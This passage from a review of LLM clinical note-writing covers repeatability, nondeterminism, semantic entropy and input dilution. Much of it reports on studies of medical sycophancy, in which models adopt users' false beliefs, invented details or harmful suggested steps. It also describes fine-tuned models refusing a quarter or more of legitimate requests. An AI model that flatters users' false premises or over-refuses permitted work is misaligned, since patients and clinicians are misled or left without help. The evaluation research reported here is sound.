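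Consistent notes weren't necessarily good ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, was perfectly consistent, but its notes were the least similar to the experts' notes. GPT-4o-mini had a consistency rate of 0% and the highest similarity, at 87.3%.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% for similarity even though its notes weren't all identical, probably because the score is a median. If nine of the ten notes were identical, 36 of the 45 pairs would match exactly and the median would be 100%, even if the tenth note contained an invented heart attack. The table fits this explanation, since the models that scored 100% were exactly those of the six with more than half their pairs identical.

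No clinician checked the notes for errors, which the researchers say is left for future work. They recommend Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small for local use in hospitals, and are considering both for a note-taking tool they are developing. The study is evidence that these models tend to repeat their text, but it provides little evidence about whether that text is correct.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

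ChatGPT-4 got only about half of the facts right in all three notes, while twelve other models produced notes with nearly the same meaning ten times in a row. The settings explain some of this difference. Kernberg used a chat product with random sampling and a one-line prompt, while Carandang turned the randomness down and gave the models a list of headings to follow. Most of Carandang's models were also newer.

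But the studies might have disagreed even about the same notes, because BERTScore hardly changes when one fact does. Suppose a second version of a 400-token note adds only the word "fever", which a checklist would count as an addition. If the closest match for "fever" in the first version is "chills", with a similarity of 0.7, and the other 400 tokens match perfectly, the average for the second note is 400.7/401, or 99.93%. Combining this with the 100% for the first note gives a score of about 99.96%. The real score would be a little lower, because the added word would also slightly change the numbers for its neighbours.

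The last column of the table is another reason for caution. A model's note and an expert's note on the same visit will use different words and often include different facts, yet they still score between 80% and 88%. Notes that score 97% could therefore still differ on several clinical points.

*Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) shows this in a related task. A model repeatedly wrote exercise plans for six patient scenarios. The plans for each scenario were highly similar in meaning, but the recommended exercise intensity varied, and that may be the most important number in the plan for a patient with a heart condition.

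Exact matching has the opposite fault: it counts "no fever" and "denies fever" as a failure. Comparing one fact at a time avoids both problems but takes more work. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* did this for knee replacement patients. Each of its three runs made 408 yes-or-no style classifications. Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of these, so 14 to 20 classifications differed between them, although average performance was similar in all three.

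Shyr and colleagues offer a more general framework, with scores for both repeatability and reproducibility. Their *semantic* score uses another model to turn each complete answer into a list of numbers, $e$, that represents its meaning. It then averages the similarity over all pairs of $R$ runs and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r,e_s)\right).$$

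To measure reproducibility, the researchers average the lists of numbers for each prompt and compare the averages between prompts. The rescaling makes the scores look better by turning a raw similarity of 0.90 into 0.95. Because each list represents a whole note, the score would probably also change little if a note added a single symptom.

Their *internal* score is based on the probabilities behind the text. Two runs may both produce "meningitis" whether the model gave it a probability of 95% or rated several other diagnoses almost as likely. The result is less stable in the second case, even if the words happen to agree. The score is useful because it reflects this, but it also falls when the probability is split between "reports" and "describes", which makes no clinical difference.

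When Shyr's group applied the framework to diagnosis, the scores depended on the model, the prompt and the type of case, so a hospital can't assume that a repeatability score from one task applies to another. For ChatGPT-4 on exam questions, the group found that the scores were generally unrelated to accuracy, except that steadier probabilities were associated with correct diagnoses when the prompt asked for intuitive reasoning.

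### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same note

Even at temperature zero, the output can change from run to run if the tokens' scores vary slightly, as they do on most commercial services.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Computers running real models keep more digits, but they perform an enormous number of additions for every token.

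A computer that added the numbers in the same order each time would always get the same total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. A doctor's note can therefore change because the server has become busier, even though the note contains nothing from other users' requests.

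These differences are tiny, and usually the same token still scores highest. But as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, they can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are almost equal. The model then continues from a different word. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the differences also build up from layer to layer and from token to token.

Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". There were 80 different answers in total, and the most common appeared 78 times. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were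 identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, and many differences between clinical notes will be equally harmless. But if "fever" and "cough" are nearly tied as the next word after "chills", the model could likewise write either one. Models that reason at length before answering may be especially vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small early rounding differences could lead these models to reason differently and affect their accuracy. Changing the number or type of processors also changed the output.

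In some systems, lowering the temperature to zero does very little to improve consistency, and the choice of model can matter much more. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* had two models classify the same 400 questionnaires five times. A GPT model was inconsistent on 16.5% of them at a temperature of 0.1 and on 15.5% at zero. A Gemini model was inconsistent on about 1% at either setting.

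The service that runs the model can also affect how consistent its answers are. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent 70 prompts five times to Claude Haiku 4.5 through two services. Two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 3.4% of the time on average through Anthropic's own service, and never through Amazon's. Only a few prompts caused the difference, so it could be partly chance. But it suggests that the models in Carandang's table, which were run on particular servers in 2025, might score differently elsewhere.

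Hidden updates can also change the output. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that users can't always see when a company has changed a model, and that the new version may answer an identical prompt differently. This is a failure of reproducibility, because a condition has changed, but to the doctor it looks like poor repeatability. Some companies let users fix the random seed and supply a code, a "system fingerprint", meant to identify the version in use. According to *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, studies found that neither made the output reproducible, and that responses could differ even when the fingerprint was the same.

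That review recommends running an open model locally, locking its version and recording every prompt. A hospital that did so could also use software like Thinking Machines', although it slows the model down. In the company's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. A hospital that relies on a commercial service is limited to the controls its provider offers.

### Repeat runs with newer models

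A limited search found no 2026 study in which current models summarised the same clinical source several times. The closest evidence comes from other medical tasks, where newer models' output still varies.

The device document study included two of the strongest models of September 2026. Two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 8.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but the intervals were too wide to show clearly which was more consistent. Even when all five runs gave the same label, they often cited different passages as evidence, on up to 30 of the 70 prompts depending on the model and service. Writing a clinical summary is more like choosing passages than choosing a label, because the model has to select what to include, so summaries may vary more than the label figures suggest.

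Full sentences varied more in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026). Each of three models wrote 120 exercise plans at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 different texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 33. Like Carandang's consistency rate, these counts treat texts as different even when the change in wording is trivial.

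*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical answers with word-for-word quotes, and ran the whole test three times. On one measure of how well the quotes supported the claims, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. A company that published only its best run would report a score nearly six points higher than if it published only its worst. Each score is an average over more than 500 claims, so results for individual claims could have varied much more between runs than the average did.

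### Using disagreement to find confabulations

Variation between runs can also help to find errors. A model will probably write 5 mg in nearly every run if the transcript clearly gives that dose. But if the transcript gives no dose and the model makes one up, it may write 5 mg in one run and 10 mg in the next.

Farquhar and colleagues use this idea in a measure called *semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness switched on. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "No fever" and "the patient is afebrile" would go together. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

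$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose a patient says she has no fever, and eight of ten runs record "no fever" while two record "fever". The entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2)$, or about 0.50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten agreed, 0.69 if they split evenly, and 2.30 if every answer meant something different. It would also be 0.50 if eight runs recorded "fever" and two recorded "no fever", so a high value is a reason for the doctor to check the fact but doesn't show which version is right.

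More runs make an inconsistency easier to detect. If a model writes "fever" in a fifth of its notes, the chance that all the notes include it or all omit it is about 52% with three notes, but only about 11% with ten.

Farquhar's group tested semantic entropy on short answers to questions in trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and mathematics, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. It was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers, was 69%. This is a useful improvement, but a doctor who relied on semantic entropy would still miss many errors and check many correct facts. The models also answered without a source, so the figures may not apply to summaries.

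A whole note is harder to check than a short answer, because two runs may cover different topics. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers compared the new answers with the original claim. A consultation note with 30 claims would need at least 90 extra answers. The method would also raise some false alarms. In one test, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and it might do the same with "5 mg" and "5 mg in the morning".

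A hospital that makes its model perfectly repeatable loses this signal, since ten identical notes have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. It could keep both repeatability and the signal by writing the note at temperature zero and running the check at a higher temperature. The check would still miss errors the model makes consistently. It would also miss most omissions, because it starts from the claims in the note. If the note leaves out Mrs Lane's penicillin rash, there is no claim about penicillin to turn into a question.

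## False or leading statements from the user

A model's note can change from run to run even when the request stays the same. It might change further, and in a more predictable direction, if the request contains a mistake or reveals what the user believes. However, most experiments on medical sycophancy test how a false statement from the user changes a model's advice, diagnosis or other requested writing, rather than its summaries. A limited search found no published experiment that kept a patient's chart fixed, varied what the doctor seemed to believe, and counted the facts that changed in the summary.

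The closest match is *ReLay* (2026), in which models use information about individual readers to write them plain-language summaries of medical research abstracts. *ReLay* checks whether the medical literature supports what the model added and whether the summary reinforces a prejudice. The evidence for clinical summaries is indirect, because the models summarise abstracts rather than patient charts and are given a reader's background rather than a suspected diagnosis.

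### How training can reward agreement

After a language model has learned to continue text, its developer usually trains it further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model gives such answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes how a model can appear helpful by assuming that the user is right.

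Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. In the standard method, the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards, $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, and training pushes the model towards

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to it. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack and only two answers are possible, one that agrees and one that disagrees. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A model that originally agreed 10% of the time would then agree 14% of the time with $\beta=1$, but 87% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Real training stops short of this ideal and involves many kinds of request, so the numbers only illustrate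 the mechanism.

If the raters had instead preferred the disagreeing answer 60% of the time, the same training with $\beta=0.1$ would have reduced agreement to about 0.2%. Whether training increases or reduces agreement therefore depends on which answer the raters prefer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, credits Shapira and Benade with showing that preference training amplifies sycophancy when the comparisons favour answers that match the user's premise.

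The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, they found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks and concluded that training was the likely cause. Judging by its title, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) seems to dispute this explanation. It examines where in training sycophancy emerges and measures three behaviours that are often called sycophancy: changing a factual answer when the user objects, siding with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A chart summary could show the first behaviour without flattering the user.

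### A letter about one drug under two names

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the generic and brand names of the same painkiller. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, used 50 such pairs to test whether models would write something they had the knowledge to reject. They asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The drugs ranged from very common to fairly rare in the text that models learn from. The models were run at a temperature of zero.

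The same group had shown in an earlier study that the models could match these brand and generic names almost perfectly. Without that check, a false letter might reflect ignorance instead of sycophancy. But the matching test used separate requests, so it doesn't show that the models used these matches when they wrote the letter.

| Model | Refusals out of 50, plain request | Refusals out of 50, with both hints |
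|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | at least 33 |

One of the hints gave the model permission to refuse. On its own, this raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o but made little difference to the Llama models. The other hint was an instruction to recall how the two names were related before answering. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the correct reason in all 47 refusals, but the small Llama refused 33 times without giving the correct reason.

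Permission to refuse is easy to add to any prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall hint is less practical, because someone has to know in advance which fact in the request is wrong. A doctor who knew that would presumably not send the request.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples of false requests paired with good refusals from larger models. They tested the fine-tuned models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training set. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, with a correct reason in 79, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 30 to 99, with a correct reason in 70. Refusals also rose when the researchers replaced drugs with singers, writers and their pseudonyms, or places with two names, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a list of drugs.

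The fine-tuned models may also have learned to refuse too much. Chen's group wrote 20 legitimate requests, ten of them about real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious fault in a hospital tool, though the group describes the result as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rate could be from 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and from 19% to 64% for Llama.

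The recalls also show that the original request is slightly less illogical than the paper suggests. Two products with the same active ingredient can differ if one manufacturer contaminates a batch, so a warning about only one of them could be true. The models had no reason to think this warning was true, but a system that rejected every such warning would sometimes be wrong.

All five models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it isolates a false premise in a writing request. A request to "summarise Mrs Lane's history of heart failure" when she has none has the same structure. Refusing outright would be a poor response, though, because her doctor still needs a summary.

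### A clinician's reasoning in the prompt

Doctors sometimes form wrong hypotheses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps. Some models ran at several reasoning settings, which control how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, making 21 versions in all.

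The researchers first gave each version the case alone, then the case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In the expert condition, the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. In the misleading condition, the researchers left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. The gain is hard to interpret because, as the researchers point out, a model could achieve it by copying the clinician's list. The loss varied widely between models, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its own reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

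Clinicians had also graded the harm that each bad next step could cause. The researchers ran every case 20 times and counted how many of these steps the models repeated, here averaged over the 21 versions:

| Potential harm | Steps repeated in at least one run | Steps repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
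| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The middle column looks alarming, but it exaggerates what a doctor who asks once would see. A step with only a 5% chance of appearing in any one run has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs. The last column is closer to a measure of steady influence. Even there, GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most runs, while ten of the 21 versions repeated none. (The percentages for individual models fit a total of 27 potentially fatal steps, so each step counts for almost four points.)

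Deleting every step that appears in half the runs or fewer would remove much of the harm. This filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested and removed 20.5%. It is less attractive for summaries because it could delete a rare but true fact, such as a penicillin rash.

Admitting doubt worked well in some cases. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with prompts saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, that the user was inexperienced, or both. GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading reasoning, and all three models kept the benefit of expert reasoning. The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to an average of 1.2%. But GPT-5 still repeated between 37% and 52% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 41% without the extra wording.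 Doctors who are wrong but confident would also have no reason to add this wording.

A model that rarely gives in to users may also reject valid corrections. In a separate test, a simulated clinician argued for a different diagnosis from the one the model had chosen. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time it had been wrong, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. GPT-5 with reasoning on abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. A test that included only mistaken clinicians would have missed the rejected corrections.

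Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician simply asserted a wrong one (73.9% of cases) than when the clinician gave reasons for it (42.9%). The researchers suggest that the model treats a bare assertion as authoritative, though they didn't test this. This is a concern for summaries because a request such as "summarise the admissions for his heart failure" asserts the diagnosis without giving reasons.

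### One invented detail in the case

A false statement can also be part of the case description. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one made-up medical detail into ordinary clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Adding a cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

This was a fall of nearly 90%, which suggests that the model could often avoid building on the invented detail but didn't do so by default. But a model instructed to distrust unfamiliar details might also reject a rare disease that the patient really has or a new drug that they really take, so a fair test would include cases with true but unusual details.

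In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used a similar method in orthodontics. Of their 100 questions for five models, 45 deliberately named something that doesn't exist, so any substantive detail a model gave about it was unsupported. They add that a single hallucination rate treats an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol as equally serious.

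The 65% figure can't be applied to summaries because it counts adopting a detail and elaborating on it together. If a chart contains a made-up syndrome, a summary that repeats the name is faithful to its source, as is one that copies a doctor's mistake. Adding symptoms or a treatment for the syndrome would be confabulation. Flagging the entry as unfamiliar would be better than repeating it, but that requires medical knowledge outside the chart.

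Models can also do harm by faithfully repeating false information. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* covers a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* whose co-senior author, Eyal Klang, also worked on the GPT-5 paper. Klang warns that a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note "as if it were standard care". He says that how a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct.

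### Newer models and persistent users

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models in longer conversations. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases from two sets of diagnostic problems. After the model listed its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient claimed to have a particular disease and repeated the claim over three turns without adding any symptoms. The claimed disease was a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome".

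The models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations overall and in 32.1% when the belief was a plausible alternative. The two commercial models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible alternative in 10.7% of conversations and an invented disease in none, while GPT-5.6 Luna adopted them in 15.7% and 2.8%. The open model Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease in half of conversations, and MedGemma, a version of it with medical training, did so in 26.2%.

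GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, and most of those changes were to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease caused more changes than most of those who named one, so the models seem to react partly to disagreement itself. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since one of the two sets of problems is hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong.

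In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied people seeking advice on behalf of an older parent, a child or an animal. They wrote 450 cases, 150 for each group, from clinical guidelines and other professional references. In each case, a simulated caregiver either asked a neutral question or stated a preference for worse care, and the conversation continued for up to five turns. The facts about the patient stayed the same.

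Six models gave appropriate first answers to between 88.0% and 96.4% of the neutral questions, and a small Qwen model did so for 74.4%. Among the cases each model had first answered appropriately, by the fifth turn a preference for worse care had raised the share of inappropriate answers by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points more than neutral follow-up questions did. Claude Sonnet 5's share of inappropriate answers rose from 7.1% at the first answer to 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth turn. In one case it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up, while still raising objections.

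These totals count a conversation as a failure once the model gives an inappropriate answer, even if it later corrects itself. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the conversations, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of them also found more failures when the caregiver preferred worse care.

Repeated pressure had a large effect in both studies, but a summary usually involves one request, so the first answers in the caregiver study are a better guide to summarisation. Under a stated preference for worse care, every model except the small Qwen gave inappropriate first answers between 2.3% and 8.1% of the time. These rates may overstate the effect of the preference, because the researchers had selected cases with an appropriate neutral answer, and a second neutral run might have produced some inappropriate answers by chance.

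Neither study evaluated a summary of a patient's record. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, a short summary in ordinary language served only to give the simulated patient the diagnoses.

### From advice to summaries

Part of the mechanism should carry over to summaries, since a suspected diagnosis in the request can make related words more probable there too. The March 2026 study found something similar when clinicians' suggestions reappeared in what looked like independent analysis, even though the prompt told the model to do its own work. This could be harder to notice in a summary, because a doctor who reads "history of heart failure" will assume it came from the chart, when it may have come from the doctor's own request.

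Models might give in less often when summarising than when advising, at least when the chart is short enough for the contrary evidence to stand out. Chen's models had to rely on their training to reject the letter, whereas the evidence against heart failure should be in Mrs Lane's chart. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that grounding, which usually means supplying evidence for the model to answer from, reduced medical sycophancy in single answers and in longer conversations.

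The same study found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Rates averaged 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors but ranged from 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. If the type of question matters this much, a rate measured for diagnosis or advice can't predict the rate for summaries, even with the same model.

A summary also differs from a diagnostic test in that it is supposed to change with the user's concern, as with the heart attack and pneumonia prompts in the 2024 JAMA demonstration. In a diagnostic test, the right answer stays the same whatever the user believes, so any movement towards a false belief is a failure.

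Most importantly, these experiments measure what a model says but largely fail to measure which facts from the record it omits. Mr Reed's sycophantic summary would mislead a doctor mainly by omitting his normal troponin results. A model could do well in all the experiments above and still write that summary, because it could do so without accepting a false diagnosis or repeating a harmful suggestion.

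Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that such selection matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that assistants were more sycophantic when they stored information from earlier conversations. When the researchers replaced the stored extracts with summaries that covered both the user's and the assistant's sides of the conversation, sycophancy was lower than with any of the off-the-shelf memory systems they tested, and factual recall was as good. A clinical summary could cause a similar problem if it included a patient's fear of a heart attack but omitted the doctor's reasons for ruling one out.

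### A test with paired prompts

To show sycophancy in summaries, an experimenter could start with many charts like Mr Reed's and have clinicians list the important facts for and against a suspected diagnosis before any model runs. For a heart attack, his smoking and high blood pressure would go on one list, and his normal ECG, normal troponin tests and reflux on the other. The model would then summarise each chart under several requests:

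- a neutral request for his earlier admissions;
- the same request in different words, still neutral;
- a request that mentions a concern about a heart attack;
- a request that mentions a concern about pneumonia;
- a request that assumes a diagnosis he has never had, such as heart failure.

The second neutral request shows how much rewording alone affects the summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which is about unconfirmed diagnoses already in the chart, similarly compares each distorted summary with a neutral rephrasing as a control. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends varying the user's position, changing the order of the material, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. Separate scoring would keep a polite sentence such as "I understand your concern about his heart" from counting as sycophancy.

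Each request would need many runs. If $q_i$ is the share of summaries that include fact $i$, a simple score for the heart attack request is

$$D=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in\text{for}}\left(q_i^{\text{concern}}-q_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in\text{against}}\left(q_i^{\text{concern}}-q_i^{\text{neutral}}\right).$$

Suppose that neutral summaries include 70% of the facts on each list, those for a heart attack and those against it. If mentioning a heart attack raises both figures to 90%, the model has selected for relevance and $D$ is zero. If it raises the facts in favour to 90% but cuts the facts against to 30%, $D$ is 0.6. Clinicians would first have to match the two lists for importance, because a model might reasonably keep a strong risk factor and drop weak contrary evidence. Invented facts, such as pain spreading to the left arm, would need a separate count.

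Detecting a small effect would take many summaries. If the normal troponin tests appear in 90% of neutral summaries and 80% of the others, a study would need about 200 independent summaries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 90% to 50% would take only about 20 of each. Summarising one chart 200 times would establish the effect only for that chart, so most of the effort should go into adding patients.

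The heart failure request is different because the user may know something that isn't in the chart, for example from a cardiologist's letter that arrived that morning. The experimenter would have to decide whether the request counts as part of the source, and tell the model. A good summary could then read "The requesting doctor mentions heart failure, but the record contains no such diagnosis." This would be useful whether or not the doctor was right. Some requests should therefore contain true information that is missing from the chart, so that a model can't score well by dismissing everything the user says.

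Finally, other doctors could estimate the probability of a heart attack without seeing the requests. One group would read a neutral summary of Mr Reed's chart, another would read the summary written for a worried colleague, and a third would read the chart itself. If the worried colleague's summary led to estimates further from the chart readers' than the neutral summary did, the change in the request would have worsened readers' judgement of the same patient.

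## Extra test results, scoring criteria and irrelevant details in the input

A user can also change a model's output without expressing any belief, simply by giving it more text to work from. The extra text might be a page of test results, a scoring guide in the prompt or a remark about someone else's illness. The chart of Mr Reed, whose chest pain in 2023 turned out to be acid reflux, can illustrate what each might do:

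| Mechanism | What might go wrong in Mr Reed's summary | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts diluted | The summary omits his normal troponin tests because the chart contains 200 other results | Diagnosis, mainly with models from 2023 |
| Criteria copied as findings | The prompt lists left arm pain as a sign to look for, and the summary reports it as a symptom | Summaries of psychiatric interviews |
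| Irrelevant cues treated as evidence | After a remark about his neighbour's heart attack, the summary leans towards heart disease | Diagnosis, exam questions and advice to patients |

### More test results, worse diagnoses

Kernberg's group couldn't separate the effect of a long transcript from that of a complicated visit. One way to separate them is to vary the amount of information about the same patient, as Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) did for diagnosis in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. They used 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

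In the main version of the test, the model received the history of the illness, the physical examination, the relevant laboratory results and the findings from abdominal scans, without the radiologists' conclusions, which would have revealed the answer. The researchers compared this with giving the model the history and only one of the other three sources. They used Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM, all 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, because the database's rules prohibited sending records to companies such as OpenAI.

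Average accuracy was 58.8% for Llama 2 Chat, 67.8% for OASST and 65.1% for WizardLM when the models had all the information, but they usually did better with less. With only the history and radiology reports, accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 percentage points for Llama 2 Chat and 16.5 for WizardLM. With only the history and laboratory results, accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.5 for OASST and 8.6 for WizardLM. These gains are surprising because the researchers had removed relevant information.

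These gains were measured one disease at a time, which makes them harder to interpret. A model that answered "pancreatitis" for every patient would score 100% on pancreatitis and zero on the other three diseases. Seeing only blood tests may have made the models more likely to diagnose pancreatitis in any patient, as well as better at recognising it. The best source of information also differed between diseases, so a doctor would need to suspect the right disease before knowing what to withhold.

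Accuracy also depended on the order of the information. The three sources can follow the history in six orders, and changing only the order moved Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18.0 points, or about 97 of the 538 patients. The largest shifts for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. Random sampling can't explain these shifts, since the models always chose the most probable token, and neither can dilution, since the amount of information stayed the same.

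One possible explanation for dilution is *attention*, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens before it scores the next one. In the standard form, a token with relevance score $s_i$ gets the weight

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)},$$

so all the weights add up to 1. Suppose that one abnormal blood result has a score of 3 and every other token has a score of zero. Among 100 other tokens, the result gets about 17% of the weight, but among 1,000 it gets only 2%. Real models perform this step many times over and can learn to give a key fact a much higher score, so longer inputs don't have to dilute it. Hager and colleagues didn't examine the models' attention.

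Limits specific to these models may account for part of the effect. They could take in only 4,096 tokens. The average case needed 2,080, but the longest needed 15,023. When a case didn't fit, the model first summarised the scan reports, so for some patients "all the information" included the model's own summary and any errors in it.

The models were also very bad at interpreting laboratory results. Even when given the normal range, Llama 2 Chat correctly labelled only 26.5% of low results and 50.1% of high ones. Hager and colleagues found that removing all the normal results generally improved diagnosis. The shorter input may have helped, but removing them also did part of the interpretation for the model, since every remaining result was abnormal.

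Filtering out normal results would be a poor way to prepare a chart for summarising, because it would delete Mr Reed's normal troponin tests.

### Whether newer models still show the effect

The models that Hager and colleagues tested are now outdated, and none of the newer studies described here repeats their comparison between giving a model one source and giving it every source. The closest evidence is mixed.

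*Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) compared diagnoses from the first 24 hours of intensive care data with diagnoses from the complete record. With the complete record, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 59.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 68.5% to 57.1% for DeepSeek V3.1. It also fell for the other two models, but none of the four declines was statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 184 patients, which is too small to detect a five-point fall reliably. A patient's main problem can also change during a stay, so diagnosis from the complete record may be harder for reasons other than the record's length.

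In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026), more information seemed to help. DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed 69 of 101 liver patients from basic details and imaging findings, 73 when the researchers added the complaint or history, and 77 when they also added key laboratory results. A gain of four patients at each step could be due to chance. The researchers also chose which results to add, so the model didn't have to find the useful ones among dozens of others.

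Models do better when they are given the facts than when they have to request them. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right diagnosis in 69% of cases when it received everything at once, but in 35% when it had to ask for each piece of information. The Llama 2 models in the 2024 study also did 11 to 13 points worse when they had to request the examinations themselves. The case for dilution therefore depends on what happens when a model that already has the most useful source receives more information.

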